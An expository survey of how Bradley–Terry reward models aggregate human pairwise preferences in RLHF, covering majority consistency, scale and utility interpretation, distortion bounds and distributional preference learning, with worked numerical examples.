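Ge and colleagues propose a different rule rather than changing the data. The rule fills the ranking from the top. The candidates for each place are the items that some linear reward could put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference, and the place goes to the candidate that wins the most pairwise majorities. The rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. It also ranks first any item that most annotators rank first, and an item in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up.

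These guarantees require every annotator's ranking to come from a linear reward. The number of small optimisation problems the method has to solve grows with the square of the number of items. The method also violates separability, because two groups that each produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined. It outputs only an order, so the gaps between rewards, which affect how far training shifts a policy, remain arbitrary.

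Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about annotators by adding a separate correction for each item:

r(a) = θ·φ(a) + ε(a).

The method minimizes the total correction, Σ |ε(a)|, needed to score the preferred item in every unanimous or majority pair at least η above the other. If majorities form cycles, it first removes some majority constraints, but never a unanimous one. A solution always exists, because the corrections alone can produce any ranking. The resulting rewards respect unanimity, satisfy pairwise majority consistency and rank first any item that beats all the others by a majority.

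However, a small total correction doesn't mean that a linear reward nearly works. For m items, the total is at most η × m²/4, so a small enough margin makes it arbitrarily small. Nasipuri and colleagues give a better test, which is whether some combination of the required feature differences, with positive weights, adds up to zero. If one does, no linear reward can satisfy all the constraints; otherwise, some linear reward can. Suppose three items have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, and everyone prefers the middle one to the other two. The required differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, which add up to zero, so every linear reward violates at least one of these unanimous preferences.

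The corrections exist only for items in the dataset. A new response gets just θ·φ(x), which carries none of the guarantees. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also tested a version that charges the linear part for each comparison where it falls short of the margin. Their data came from a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 of these groups' questions, which gave 2,000 statements, each with 768 features, and counted how many pairs the linear part alone put in the wrong order:

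| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest total correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Smallest correction plus charge | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

So an ordinary linear fit does contradict unanimous preferences in real rankings, though rarely. The improvement is large, but these rates measure agreement with the observed rankings, which the two new methods optimise much more directly than a Bradley–Terry fit does. Each set of four statements has only three independent score gaps, which makes 1,500 in total, so a model with 768 weights can match many of them without learning anything that applies to new statements.

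### Is preserving the order enough?

Sun and colleagues ask what a reward model has to get right when each response appears in so few comparisons. They first prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can learn the comparison probabilities if these come from a sufficiently smooth true reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and k measures how well-behaved the true reward is. With k = 4 and d = 768, ten times as much data would reduce this term by only about 1%. Sharing parameters makes learning possible, but the theorem does not show that realistic amounts of data are enough.

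They then argue that a developer doesn't need accurate probabilities, only a reward that ranks responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. This holds for choosing the best of several responses to a prompt, because any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same response. It doesn't hold for the penalised objective in RLHF, where the size of the reward differences also matters. Suppose three responses are equally likely before tuning and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. The tuned policy produces the best one 67% of the time. Changing the top reward from 2 to 10 preserves the order but raises that share to 99.98%.

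The argument also depends on there being a true order to preserve. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a true reward and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap between two rewards is larger. If the true order is A, B, C, the three-item example violates this assumption, because the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, yet people choose correctly less often when comparing A with C.

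Their theorem guarantees that a model that agrees with the annotators often enough will also agree with the true order, but this guarantee is weak when labels are noisy. If 5% of labels are wrong, no model can agree with new labels more than 95% of the time on average. Even with the most favourable constants, the theorem then guarantees the correct order for only about 11% of pairs, fewer than guessing would get right.

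Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as a practical alternative. It takes one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning become the response's score. If each response's score can be fitted freely, it equals ln(wins/losses). In the three-item example, that gives 0.41 for A, 0.58 for B and −1.05 for C, the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. But the classifier does not adjust for the strength of opponents, so the two methods can disagree when some items face harder opponents than others.

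Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators, with random errors in 5% to 38% of them. They tested each trained model by having it pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, then scoring its choice with the existing reward model. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models outperformed them when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

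These experiments support the classifier as a practical choice for noisy data. They don't show what happens when comparisons violate the Bradley–Terry model, because the simulated annotators followed it exactly, with the log odds of each choice proportional to the gap between the existing model's scores. In addition, picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not detect harm from distorted gaps between scores.

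In another set of runs, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts, and reward models trained on these labels did better than those trained on comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was greatest when a prompt's two responses were of similar quality, and randomly chosen pairs were almost as close in quality as pairs selected for their similarity. Shared parameters make comparisons across prompts usable, since each is one more feature difference. But such comparisons, such as between a poem and a tax calculation, might be much harder for human annotators than for a reward model.

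### Training on majority labels

When developers reduce several votes on a pair to a majority label, p(a,b) in the feature-matching condition becomes 1 if most annotators chose a and 0 if most chose b. With free scores and every pair included, the fit then produces not the Borda ranking but the Copeland ranking, which orders items by how many pairwise majorities they win.

Fitting to majority labels fixes the six-item example. The weights (1, 4) order every pair as the majority does, so scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A reward that orders any pair against the majority has a loss of at least ln 2 on that pair. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear reward can produce a ranking that agrees with every majority, this fit finds it. However, the best weights are infinite, so in practice the gaps between scores depend on regularisation or on when the developer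 stops training, and they are a poor measure of how many people preferred each response.

When no linear reward agrees with every majority, the fit can overrule a unanimous preference again. With free scores, the majority-vote method of Xiao and colleagues avoids this, but Ge and colleagues prove that no method that produces a linear reward from only the direction of each majority can avoid it. Their proof uses nine items with four features. Eight of them have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the others equal to 0. The ninth, S, has all four features equal to 0.2. No linear reward can rank S first, because S scores at most 80% of the largest weight's absolute value and one of the other eight items scores all of it.

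Suppose five annotators all rank S second, below various favourites, so that S beats every other item by a majority. Any linear reward must put some item above S. For each such item, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings that produce the same majorities but all place S above that item. The labels are identical in all these cases, so the method gives the same answer, and in at least one case it places an item above S when all five annotators prefer S. Vote counts would distinguish a 3–2 majority from a 5–0 one, but the majority labels don't include them.

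## Whether the fitted scores are a utility

Developers often treat a Bradley–Terry score as a utility, meaning a number for how much people value an item. This can amount to any of four claims:

- the scores predict which items people choose;
- the scores put the items in the right order;
- the gaps between scores measure how much better one item is than another;
- the scores measure how good each item is for the people it affects.

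Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, scores that predict every choice perfectly can still rank a harmful response above a harmless one.

### Predicting choices

In the weakest sense economists use, a utility is any set of numbers that reproduces a person's choices. Scores that match every comparison probability reproduce a population's choices in the same way. When no scores match every probability, the fitted scores give only approximate predictions. The errors are small in the Chatbot Arena votes but large in the three-item example.

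Even a fit that matches the pooled data perfectly may not describe any individual. Suppose 60% of people always choose a over b and the other 40% always choose b. The fit puts a ahead by 0.405, which would be right for a person who chose a 60% of the time, but nobody in this population does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person whose choices best match the pooled data a "mythical user".

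The predictions also hold only for the conditions under which people made the choices. In Simonson's apartment problem, for example, an unavailable third apartment changed how often students picked the nearer of the other two, so no single score gap can predict the choices of both groups.

### Whether the order is right

Whether scores are in the right order depends on the standard used to judge them. Xing's standard is the reward a rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. By this standard, the order can be wrong even when a Bradley–Terry model is true.

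Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare four answers to a medical question. An answer may contain a spelling mistake, a wrong dose, both or neither. Raters notice the spelling mistake easily, and 95% of them choose the answer without it when the answers are otherwise the same. Only one rater in ten notices the wrong dose and chooses the correct answer. The rest toss a coin, so the correct answer wins 55% of the time. If all the comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model with these two gaps, the scores are:

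| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct dose, no spelling mistake | 0 |
| Wrong dose, no spelling mistake | −0.20 |
| Correct dose, spelling mistake | −2.94 |
| Wrong dose, spelling mistake | −3.15 |

Raters choose a well-spelled answer with the wrong dose over a misspelled answer with the correct dose 94% of the time, and the fitted scores reproduce this preference. Neither more data nor a different sampling of pairs would change which answer scores higher.

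Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In both cases people choose each response about half the time, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the two responses similar scores.

A better estimator can't solve this problem using the same data. Given any rewards R and any levels of attention β, the defaults

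η(a,b) = ℓ(a,b) − β(a,b) × [R(a) − R(b)]

make Xing's attention equation match the data exactly. The comparison probabilities in the three-item example are therefore consistent with all of these explanations, among many others:

| Rewards of A, B and C | Attention for A–B, A–C and B–C | Defaults for A over B, A over C and B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41, 0.20, 1.99 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 0.0041, 0.0041, 1.99 | 0, 0, 0 |
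| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.41, 2.41, 2.99 |

C is the worst response under two of these explanations and the best under the third. Any given dataset is equally probable under all three, so more labels of the same kind can't distinguish between them. A prior can favour one explanation, but those labels can't correct the prior.

If we assume there are no defaults, we can recover the order of the rewards in this example. Attention can't be negative, so a majority always favours the response with the higher reward. The order must therefore be A, B, C, and the Bradley–Terry fit wrongly puts B first. The gaps between the rewards remain unknown, because any rewards in the order A, B, C fit the data with suitable levels of attention.

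### What a gap measures

The derivation of the Bradley–Terry model that Halpern and colleagues use assumes that people make random, Gumbel-distributed errors when they judge value. Under that assumption, the gap between two items' scores is the difference in their values divided by the scale of the errors. If tired annotators made errors twice as large, every gap would halve, even though nobody's values had changed.

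A score gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one item over another. In the medical example, the spelling mistake creates a gap almost 15 times as large as the one for the wrong dose, because raters notice it far more reliably. The gap for the wrong dose would stay the same if the error were ten times more dangerous but no easier to notice.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of a gap more precise without showing what caused it. Xing considers a test that must decide which of two responses is better, when the reward difference is known to be either δ or −δ and there is no default. For the test to be wrong at most 5% of the time, the number of labels must be at least

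3.24 / (βδ)².

That is 81 labels if people choose the better response 55% of the time, and 8,100 if they choose it 50.5% of the time. The number depends only on βδ, so a large difference that people barely notice can need as many labels as a small one they notice easily.

### Response times and gaze

Measurements of how people choose can provide information that the choice itself lacks. Xing looked for such information in the rotated-bar experiment, which Tavares and others first ran.

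A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still very little for one trial but accumulates over many. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

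Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a shift in the log odds about four-fifths as large as the shift for a one-step difference in angle. A developer who recorded gaze might therefore detect some of the influences that a default represents, provided that looking affects the choice and not the reverse.

Xing suggests that annotation platforms, which typically record response times, could release them. But these times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for rotated bars. An annotator who misses a wrong dose may choose quickly because the answers seem to differ only in style. Another may search carefully, find nothing and choose slowly, as they might if the answers were equally good. A developer would probably need some comparisons where the correct answer is known, as it was in the experiment, to tell these cases apart.

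### Why the gaps matter

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), where β is now the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.5, the spelling gap multiplies the odds of a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one by 361, while the dose gap multiplies the odds of the correct dose over the wrong one by only 1.5. Training therefore removes spelling mistakes far more thoroughly than wrong doses.

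A developer can correct for the unit of the scores by tuning the penalty weight β, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) makes this point for linear utilities, where two sets of weights that differ only by a positive factor lead to the same set of policies as β varies.

Tuning β can't correct the relative sizes of the gaps. Developers usually apply one β to all prompts, so if annotators agree more about formatting questions than about medical ones, the policy moves further from the starting model on formatting, regardless of which matters more to users.

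### Average utility

A stronger claim is that a score measures how much good a response does, averaged over the people who receive it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give conditions under which a Bradley–Terry fit with equal sampling at least ranks the responses by this average. Let u(a,z) be the utility of response a in hidden context z, such as the identity of the annotator, and let ū(a) be its average over contexts. The deviations u(a,z) − ū(a) must be independent and identically distributed across responses. The difference between two deviations must also have some probability of falling just above zero and some probability of falling just below it.

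The proof compares average win rates, or Borda scores. If ū(a) is higher than ū(b), then a beats b more than half the time, because their deviations are equally likely to favour either one. Against any third response, a does at least as well as b, because it has a higher average and the same distribution of deviations. So a has the higher Borda score, and the fit ranks it above b. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. For example, normally distributed deviations also satisfy the condition.

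The condition is plausible for independent slips of judgement but not for differences in taste. It excludes responses that divide people more than other responses do, and groups of responses that appeal to the same people.

When the condition fails, choices may not determine even which response has the highest average utility. The following three cases, the first adapted from a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, all produce the comparison probabilities in the three-item example. Everyone always chooses the item with the higher utility:

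| Share of people | Utilities of A, B and C: case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 28% | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 | −10, 3, 2 |
| 12% | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | −10, −9, 2 |
| Average | 6.00, 2.76, 2.00 | 2.40, 2.76, 2.00 | −1.60, 1.56, 2.00 |

A has the highest average in case 1, B in case 2 and C in case 3. The fit puts B first every time, so it ranks the highest average first in only one case. Ranking by majority vote would put A first every time, so it would also be right only once.

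Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general impossibility with two options. The first always has a utility of 0. In one case, the second has a utility of 3 for half of the people and −1 for the rest, an average of 1. In the other case, it has a utility of 1 for half and −3 for the rest, an average of −1. People split evenly between the options in both cases, so a method that uses only the comparisons must return the same scores for both. It therefore ranks the options wrongly by average utility in at least one case.

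Shirali and colleagues prove that even inconsistent choices, which might reveal how strongly people feel, can't in general identify which response has the higher average utility, for any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. In one proof, they gradually replace most of the population with indifferent people and increase everyone else's utilities to keep the averages the same. For example, suppose the average Bradley–Terry utility gap between two responses is 1. If everyone has that gap, 73% of choices favour the better response. If a tenth of people have a gap of 10 and the rest are indifferent, the figure is 55%, and if one in a hundred has a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, it is 50.5%. As the indifferent share grows towards 100%, the data approach an even split regardless of which response has the higher average.

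### Averages of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe exactly what the Borda score averages instead of utility. Let F_z(x) be the share of responses in the pool with utility below x in context z, counting ties as half. If people choose the response with the higher utility in each context, then

B(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a,z)).

Therefore, if we count a's comparison with itself as half a win, the Borda score of response a is its average percentile rank, while ū(a) is its average utility.

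Percentiles also compress differences between extreme values. If a person's utilities for the responses in the pool are roughly normal, moving a response from the average to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile by 34 points. Moving it up another two standard deviations adds only 16 points, although the gain in utility is twice as large.

This compression hurts people who have a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. They suggest that 80% of the users might have high incomes but don't assign utilities. With invented ones, the example might look like this:

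| Users | Share | Utility of grant information | Utility of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 30 | 5 |
| Average | | 9.2 | 5.0 |

If students always choose the response that is better for them, other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fit scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the grant information. Raising the grant information's utility for low-income students from 30 to 3,000 would not change either number.

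If students choose inconsistently, the strength of their preferences can affect the ranking a little. Suppose each student instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities as scores. High-income students then choose other content 73% of the time, and low-income students almost never do. Other content still ranks first, winning 58% of all comparisons. If the high-income students' utilities for the two options differed by only 0.1, this majority would choose almost at random, and the low-income students' strong preference would put grant information first, with 58% of comparisons.

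Giving more weight to extreme utilities isn't always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The percentile rule limits how much influence any group can gain from strong preferences, whether they reflect real need or fanaticism.

### Why an average?

Shirali and colleagues argue that if developers must combine the rewards of different types of people into one number, they should use a weighted sum. Choices that follow a Bradley–Terry model reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should rank responses the same way whichever constants the analyst picks.

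Suppose one type of person gives responses 1 and 2 rewards of 1 and 3, and another type gives them rewards of 5 and 2. If we rank each response by the reward of its worst-off type, response 2 comes first, because its lowest reward is 2 and response 1's is 1. Adding 10 to both of the first type's rewards doesn't change anyone's choices, but the lowest rewards become 5 for response 1 and 2 for response 2, so response 1 now comes first. Ranking by the product of the two types' rewards has the same problem, since the products go from 5 and 6 to 55 and 26. Ranking by the sum keeps the same order, since the sums go from 6 and 5 to 16 and 15.

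More generally, if rewards can take any value in a range, a combination rule that depends only on the response's own rewards and is unaffected by the constants must be a weighted sum plus a constant, under mild regularity conditions. Shirali and colleagues recommend equal weights for everyone, because unequal weights would need a strong justification. Borda scores also keep their order when the constants change, but this result doesn't cover them because they depend on the rewards of other responses too.

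This argument deals with the missing zero of each person's scale, but it assumes that everyone's scale has the same unit. Under a Bradley–Terry model, that unit depends on how consistently each person chooses. If two people care equally about a response but one annotates more carefully, that person gets larger reward gaps and more influence on the sum. Choice data don't show whether a unit of one person's reward is worth the same as a unit of another's, which is an old question in welfare economics.

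Even if everyone's rewards are measured in a common unit, the option with the highest fitted score may not have the highest average reward. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types judge short, medium and long summaries. One type gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives 4, 1 and 0, and the last gives 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary gets the highest score. Its lead is only 0.013, because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. A policy with a moderate KL penalty would therefore hardly favour it.

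They found a similar disagreement between the Borda ranking and the average reward in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Using estimated rewards for three political groups, the Borda ranking put the third of four answers first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. The average reward was highest for the last answer, "not at all likely". Because the survey asked people about their own plans, the reward here measures how common an answer is within a group, not how much good it does.

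### How much average utility can be lost

Suppose the comparison probability were a straight-line function of the utility gap, p(a,b) = 1/2 + k × [u(a) − u(b)]. Averaging over people and then over opponents would give

B(a) = 1/2 + k × (ū(a) − average utility of the pool),

so the fit would order responses by average utility. The logistic curve is almost straight for small gaps but flattens for large ones. This explains an odd result in the example by Shirali and colleagues with two types of rater, where equal sampling puts response 1 above response 2 although response 2 has the higher average reward. If everyone's choices become noisier, so that each gap has half its former effect on the log odds, the ranking switches to the order of the averages.

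Gölz and colleagues turn the curve's flattening into a bound on the loss. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each person chooses a over b with probability

σ(γ × [u(a) − u(b)]).

The number γ is the same for everyone and measures how consistently people choose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy.

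The bounds depend on the ratio between the curve's slope at zero and its average slope from zero to the largest possible gap:

D = (γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, γ is ln 99, or about 4.6, and D is 2.34.

One example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of people give response X a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives X 0 and every other response 0.01. With γ = 4.6, either response in any comparison is chosen 50% of the time, even though X's average utility is 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the others' 0.0098. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is X, and with many responses a random guess almost always misses it.

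For different methods, Gölz and colleagues prove these worst-case results:

| Method | Conditions | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per person, many responses, no limit on KL divergence | At least D |
| Nash learning from human feedback | With or without a limit on KL divergence, for any way of sampling pairs | D |
| RLHF | No limit on KL divergence, both responses drawn independently from one source | More than D, at most D² |
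| RLHF | With a limit on KL divergence | Can grow exponentially with γ |
| RLHF | With a limit on KL divergence, responses in a pair not drawn independently | No finite bound |

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy. Nash learning matches the lower bound because it compares the chosen policy directly with the best one. The proof for RLHF without a limit compares both the winning response and the best response with the pool, so the factor D enters twice, giving D², which is 5.5 when γ = 4.6. For large γ, RLHF's distortion is at least close to γ, about twice the unavoidable loss.

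A limit on KL divergence can make things worse because the policy may have to choose between two responses whose scores depend mainly on a third that it can't use. Suppose γ = 4.6 and people have these utilities:

| Share of people | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

People choose X over Y 69% of the time, but X beats Z only 4.4% of the time and Y beats Z 4.9%. If Z makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, the comparisons with Z outweigh the direct comparison between X and Y, and the fit scores Y above X. If the starting model generates X and Y equally often and almost never generates Z, the limit on KL divergence may stop training from making Z common while still allowing the policy to generate Y almost every time. The policy's average utility is then about 0.04, when it could have been 0.19.

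This example needs a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two have the same distribution, as they roughly do when people compare the starting model's own responses. Haghtalab returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and Bao in a 2026 paper whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" (listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026).

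Distortion describes the worst-case population, not a typical one, and because it is a ratio, it can make a small loss look large. In the example where 2.3% of people prefer X, missing X lowers average utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale, which can't be determined from people's choices. The bounds are most useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions, and they don't estimate how much average utility a deployed chatbot loses.

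### Constructed preferences

All these results assume that people have utilities before anyone asks them to choose. Research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic casts doubt on this. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets with similar expected values, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a lower chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

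On a common interpretation, people construct at least some of their preferences while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. Asking people to price a gamble draws their attention to the size of the prize, while asking them to choose between gambles leads them to give more weight to the chance of winning. A Bradley–Terry score would then be partly a product of the comparison task. Annotators who rated responses one at a time might produce a different order from those who compared them, and neither order would be a distorted version of a true one.

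The Bradley–Terry model's close fit to the Chatbot Arena votes is not strong evidence against this view, because all the voters used the same kind of comparison. Preferences constructed in the same way each time could follow the model closely. A better test would be to ask the same people about the same responses in several ways. If the order stayed the same, that would support the idea of an underlying preference, at least for those responses. Some preferences are also less constructed than others. People can recognize that a correct answer is better than the same answer with an obvious mistake, however the question is worded.

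### Welfare from a subset of choices

In a 2009 paper, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to draw conclusions about welfare from inconsistent choices. They treated the framing of a decision as part of the choice situation. Option A counts as better than option B if people never choose B when both are available, in any situation relevant to welfare. If the choice between A and B depends on the framing, the method leaves the two options unranked. An analyst can exclude situations where there is independent evidence that people misunderstood their options, which may let the method rank more pairs.

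In the medical example, this approach would justify ignoring the nine in ten raters who didn't notice the wrong dose. The remaining raters all choose the correct dose when the answers are otherwise the same, so support for it rises from 55% to 100%. To find out whether these raters would accept a spelling mistake to get the correct dose, the developer would have to look separately at their choices between an answer with the correct dose and a spelling mistake and one with the wrong dose and no spelling mistake.

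The method is hard to apply to ordinary preference data. With many annotators, almost every response wins some comparisons, so a rule that ranks one response above another only if people never choose the other would rank very few pairs. An analyst could apply the rule to each person separately, but would then need repeated choices from the same people and a way to resolve disagreements between them. The developer would also have to record whether annotators understood the responses and decide which mistakes disqualify a choice. That decision requires a judgement about what annotators ought to have considered, which can't be inferred from their choices.

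### Scores as an index

A more modest view is that the score is just a useful index that summarises many comparisons in one number, and a developer can use it for whatever it predicts well. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody in the population has the fitted utility, or that the gaps between scores have no meaning beyond choice consistency. Elo ratings work this way in chess, where they help predict results and arrange matches without measuring anyone's welfare.

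This is a good defence of using scores to predict choices, but a weaker defence of RLHF, which trains a policy to raise the score and so treats higher scores as better. For the medical answers, the scores predict every comparison correctly, but a policy that maximises them learns to avoid spelling mistakes much more strongly than wrong doses. A developer who regards the score only as an index therefore needs separate evidence that raising it improves something people care about, such as how many users take the correct dose.

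## Models that keep what a single score discards

In the three-item example, most people choose A over B, but a Bradley–Terry fit scores B higher. The scores alone don't show that the fit contradicts the majority. Newer models keep more of the comparison data. Some change the curve that turns scores into probabilities, others add to the score, and others replace it.

### Learning the curve

The smallest change keeps one score per item but learns the curve that converts score differences into win probabilities from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts by fitting scores with a standard curve such as the logistic. The method then sorts the pairs by score difference and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the difference grows. It refits the scores with this new curve and repeats both steps.

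For the three-item example, the first round gives:

| Comparison | Score difference | True probability | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.12 | 40% | 50% |
| A over C | 0.99 | 60% | 60% |
| B over C | 1.10 | 88% | 88% |

The curve must equal 50% at a difference of zero and can't fall after that, so its closest possible fit for B over A is 50%. The average KL divergence drops from 0.041 nats to 0.007. Further rounds can't improve on this, because a curve that never falls still implies strong stochastic transitivity, which the data violate. Scoring A above B would raise the loss to at least 0.035.

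The learned curve can be flat in places, so the model can predict an even split between two items with different scores, as it does here for A and B. Yamasaki therefore ranks items by their fitted Borda scores (their average predicted win rates) rather than their raw scores. In the example, the Borda scores are 0.69 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.26 for C, so B still comes first.

Yamasaki reports that the method can improve predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results. But after the first round, the search for the best scores can get stuck at a local optimum. The learned curve can also reach 0% or 100%, and then a single upset makes the log-likelihood minus infinity.

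### A spread of scores for each item

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each item a range of possible scores. The range is meant to represent how the item's utility varies with hidden context, such as who is judging it, so it does not shrink to a point with more data.

In the mean-and-variance version, each item has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss for one comparison is

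−ln Φ( [μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)] / √[σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If every item has the same σ, this is Thurstone's model. The categorical version instead gives each item a probability for each of several evenly spaced score levels. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a level drawn for the chosen item is higher than one drawn for the rejected item, with ties counting as half.

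Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context on a dataset with

r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average of σ²],

where the variance and the average run over items. An r² of 1 would mean that the items themselves account for all the variation in utility. In their synthetic experiment, where a hidden coin flip affects only items at or above 0.8, the model correctly gave those items a wide spread.

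They then tested DPL on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data shows that DPL detected the mixture without labels for which instruction applied.

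A dataset of responses with similar quality can also have a low r², even if the annotators agree about what they want. For example, if annotators' errors have a variance of 1, r² falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the variance of the responses' mean scores falls from 4 to 1.

The second part of the experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it scores the response that annotators judged more helpful higher.

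| Model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
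| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An item's utility falls below its 1% quantile in only 1% of contexts, so ranking by this quantile is cautious. It lowers the jailbreak rate because harmful answers to these prompts are often helpful but dangerous, which gives their utilities a wide spread and a low 1% quantile. All of the improvement comes from this caution, since both versions of DPL chose the harmful response more often than the single-score model did when they ranked responses by mean utility.

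Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores. Later support for the jailbreak result is thin, and a 2026 survey, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, still cites the original paper for it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) tested DPL on simulated annotators who followed four different reward functions. DPL detected the resulting spread but could not recover the four functions. The 2024 paper's own method, which infers a hidden variable for the annotator, did recover them.

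On the three-item example, the mean-and-variance version can come as close as we like to the true probabilities by making A's standard deviation very large. These values, for instance, give 59.7% for A over B, 60.3% for A over C and 88.0% for B over C:

| Item | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.2 | 100 | −206 |
| B | 1.66 | 1 | −0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −2.33 |

The means put A first, as the majority does. The cautious scores put A last, below an item that loses to A 60% of the time. With these values, r² is only 0.04. If 40% of people really dislike A, the caution may be justified. But A's spread would be just as wide if people agreed about A's value but found A hard to compare with the other two.

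The categorical version can match the example exactly, and in more than one way. Suppose A has a score of 4 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. B could have a score of 3 with probability 88% and 1 otherwise, while C always has a score of 2. Alternatively, B could always have a score of 2, while C has a score of 1 with probability 88% and 3 otherwise. In both cases, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so no amount of comparison data could show which case is right. But B has the highest mean in the first case and A in the second, while C has the highest 1% quantile in the first case and B in the second.

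DPL needs little extra computation, since the network only outputs a few more numbers per response. But the loss treats the two items' scores as varying independently, even though the same annotator judges both. The fitted model therefore doesn't show whether the people who like one response also like another. The impossibility theorem that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for average utility also applies to DPL, because the theorem covers any method that uses only comparisons.

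### Adding a cyclic term

A spread of scores can't represent every pattern. The mean-and-variance version can't produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The categorical version can produce weak cycles, as some sets of dice do. A more direct approach is to keep one score per item and add a separate effect for each pair.

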